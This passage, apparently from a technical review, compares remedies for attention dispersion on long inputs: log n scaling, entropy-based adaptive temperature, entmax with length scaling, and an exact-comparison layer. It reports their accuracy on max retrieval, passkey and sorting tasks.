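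Qwen, a family of language models, uses a variant that leaves the scores unchanged up to the training length and multiplies them by ln n/ln n₀ beyond it. Both versions add almost no computation, and Qwen's works on an already trained model.

Log n scaling works as the theory predicts when the gap between the largest item and its rivals is fixed. Mohsenvand applied it to the hand-set SET layer, in which a correct pair of cards always scores 1.5 higher than the closest wrong pair. With λ set to ln(2P)/1.5 for P pairs, the layer was right on every table tested, up to 364 cards. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the same layer had begun to fail at 48.

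The results are less clear-cut for language models. Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. They raised Qwen's multiplier to various powers, in steps of 0.5, and measured how well the model predicted books and scientific papers. The default exponent of 1 was not the best for either kind of text. The best exponent was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. The growth of Λ in the model's attention scores gave similar exponents, about 2.3 and 1.75.

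This is good support for the theory, but not for any particular exponent. Each estimate of Λ's growth comes from four lengths within a factor of four of each other and from nine documents in total. The differences in λ are also small, since at 32,768 tokens an exponent of 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33. A model can also predict text well without every head singling out one token.

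A second experiment gave contrary evidence. Hayase and Karakida trained a small GPT-2 model with a separate multiplier for each position, as in the experiment that motivated Scalable-Softmax. The learned multipliers grew roughly as log n raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.46, well below 1.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison for max retrieval. At 4,096 items, networks trained with Scalable-Softmax reached 44.7% accuracy, against 24.1% with ordinary softmax and 43.4% with softmax at a very low fixed temperature of 0.0004. Most of the gain is therefore available without any growth in λ, as one would expect if λ has to grow by a factor of 240 and the logarithm only triples it.

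### Choosing the temperature from the entropy

Log n scaling depends only on the number of tokens, so it sharpens a head's attention even on inputs where that attention is already sharp. The adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues looks at the attention weights instead. It computes softmax once, measures the entropy H of the result, and then computes softmax again with a new inverse temperature:

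λ = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

To find this formula, they collected lists where the maximum did not have the highest score. For each list, they found the temperature that gave the maximum the most weight, then fitted a curve to the results. The formula is therefore a compromise between dispersion and misranking. They use it only to sharpen attention, so they leave the scores unchanged when it gives a λ below 1.

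Without retraining, this raised accuracy on max retrieval from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and the formula may explain why. With the published coefficients, λ never exceeds about 2.4, and it drops below 1 once the entropy passes about 6, the entropy of an even split among some 400 tokens. An even split among 4,096 tokens has an entropy of 8.3, so the correction switches off on the lists where attention is most spread out.

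Veličković and colleagues also tested the method on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a language model carries out thirty textbook algorithms in text. Using the formula only at test time didn't work well. Many of the numbers take up several tokens, so a head shouldn't always concentrate on one token. They therefore fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the adaptive temperature in every head and compared it with a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The adaptive model did better on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose inputs are longer than the lists used to derive the formula. Since the model could also adjust its queries and keys during fine-tuning, the gains can't be attributed to the sharper softmax alone.

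The method requires a second softmax for each head. Veličković and colleagues derived a version that processes the scores in a stream, so it still works with memory-saving attention code.

### Attention that can be exactly zero

Entmax, which Vasylenko and colleagues studied, replaces softmax's exponential with a function that can reach zero:

weight of token j = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α−1))

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and larger values of α give more tokens a weight of exactly zero.

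At α = 2, a token's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. If the items 3, 9 and 5 have scores of 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, τ is 3.5, so the 9 gets all the attention. In general, a token gets no attention if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the top score, however long the list is.

Closer rivals keep some weight, but even many of them do less harm than under softmax. In the running example, two 8s together outweigh a 9 under softmax. With entmax at α = 2 and a gap of 0.5 between the 9 and each 8, the 9 gets two thirds of the attention in [9, 8, 8]. Against m copies of 8, it gets ½ + ½/(m + 1), which is always more than half.

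Random real numbers still cause trouble, because more and more of them fall within 1/(α − 1) of the top. Raising α narrows that window, but if α is too large, entmax behaves like argmax and the gradient disappears. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined a moderate α of 1.5 with scores that grow with length. They multiply the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ, and in their general version each head computes β and γ from the current token. On max retrieval they fixed γ and let the network learn β:

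| Attention | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.2% | 86.7% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.4% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Top 2 scores only | 99.4% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Entmax, α = 64 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
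| Entmax with length scaling, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

With γ = 3, the growing part of the multiplier rises 27-fold between 16 and 4,096 items, which is much closer to the calculated 240 than the logarithm's factor of 3. Faster growth isn't always better, since γ = 4 gives a factor of 81 but brought accuracy back down to 45.9%. Each row is the best of several training runs, and Vasylenko and colleagues generally chose checkpoints by their accuracy at eight times the training length. The figures may therefore be somewhat higher than in a typical run.

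The advantage carried over to retrieval from text. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a passkey in 16,000 tokens. The models succeeded 0.8% of the time with softmax, 1.2% with entmax alone, 75.2% with Scalable-Softmax and 97.4% with entmax and length scaling. On a harder version of the test with 8,000 tokens, entmax with length scaling was still the best, but it succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

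Sorting improved less. The models had two layers, used a position encoding in half their heads, and were trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens. With entmax and length scaling, they correctly sorted every list of 128, 79.7% of lists of 256, and no lists of 512. Without any position encoding, ordinary softmax sorted 97.6% of lists of 128 and length scaling made entmax worse, so the right amount of sharpening evidently depends on the rest of the model.

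Entmax requires training the model with it from the start, and finding the threshold takes specialised code to run fast.

### Counting exact comparisons

Mohsenvand's layer replaces learned priority scores with counts. For each item, it counts how many others outrank it, and the answer is the item with a count of zero. In [9, 3, 5], the counts are 0, 2 and 1, so the answer is 9. The size of the gap doesn't affect the count, so 0.9998 outranks 0.9997 as clearly as 9 outranks 3.

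More generally, the layer stores a vector for every ordered pair of items. For each pair, it runs two learned yes-or-no tests on each remaining item, one for the item's relation to each member of the pair, and counts the items that pass both. It then outputs only whether one count is larger than another and whether the two are equal. Such hard tests have no useful gradient, so during training the layer uses them to compute its answers but updates its weights with the slope of a smooth curve instead.

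After training on lists of at most 16 items, the layer was right on at least 99.95% of lists at every length up to 16,384, in all ten training runs.

The same study shows that the exact count matters. Mohsenvand trained a network with the same comparisons but a soft count, and its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When the trained weights were used with hard comparisons, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every length, so the network had learned to compare correctly and the soft count caused the errors. Small errors add up as the list grows. If each lower item wrongly added 0.001 to the maximum's count, the total error would be 0.015 with 15 lower items and 4.1 with 4,095.

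Because the numbers affect the answer only through comparisons, replacing them with any others in the same order can't change it. Mohsenvand tested this property on 41 trained models for other algorithms, and none of the 5.3 million answers changed.

The general layer requires a lot of computation because it tests every pair of items against each possible third item. Its work grows as n³ for each channel in each loop, so doubling the list multiplies the work by eight. For a single query, a softmax head's work grows only in proportion to n. Counting the rivals that outrank each item takes only about n² comparisons, so a layer built solely to find a maximum could need less computation. The comparison is also built into the architecture, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary attention head could learn to compare so precisely.

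### Which failures each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Dispersion | Misranking | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log n scaling | Prevents it at a fixed, large enough gap, otherwise delays it | No | Optional for Qwen's version, needed to learn Scalable-Softmax's s |
| Adaptive temperature | Delays it slightly | No | None on max retrieval, fine-tuning on CLRS-Text |
| Entmax with length scaling | Removes distant rivals, delays the effect of close ones | Not directly | Yes |
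| Exact comparisons | Removes it | Yes | Yes, with a new architecture |

Scaling and entmax leave the order of the scores unchanged, so neither can undo a class offset.

Training with sharper attention could still reduce misranking indirectly, because the network then learns different scores. In the max-retrieval results, Mohsenvand's softmax networks got only 36.3% of lists of 4,096 right even with hard attention, while networks trained with length-scaled entmax reached 62.7%. This is weak evidence, because the two studies trained their networks differently. A more direct test would be to apply hard attention to the trained entmax networks and see which errors remain.
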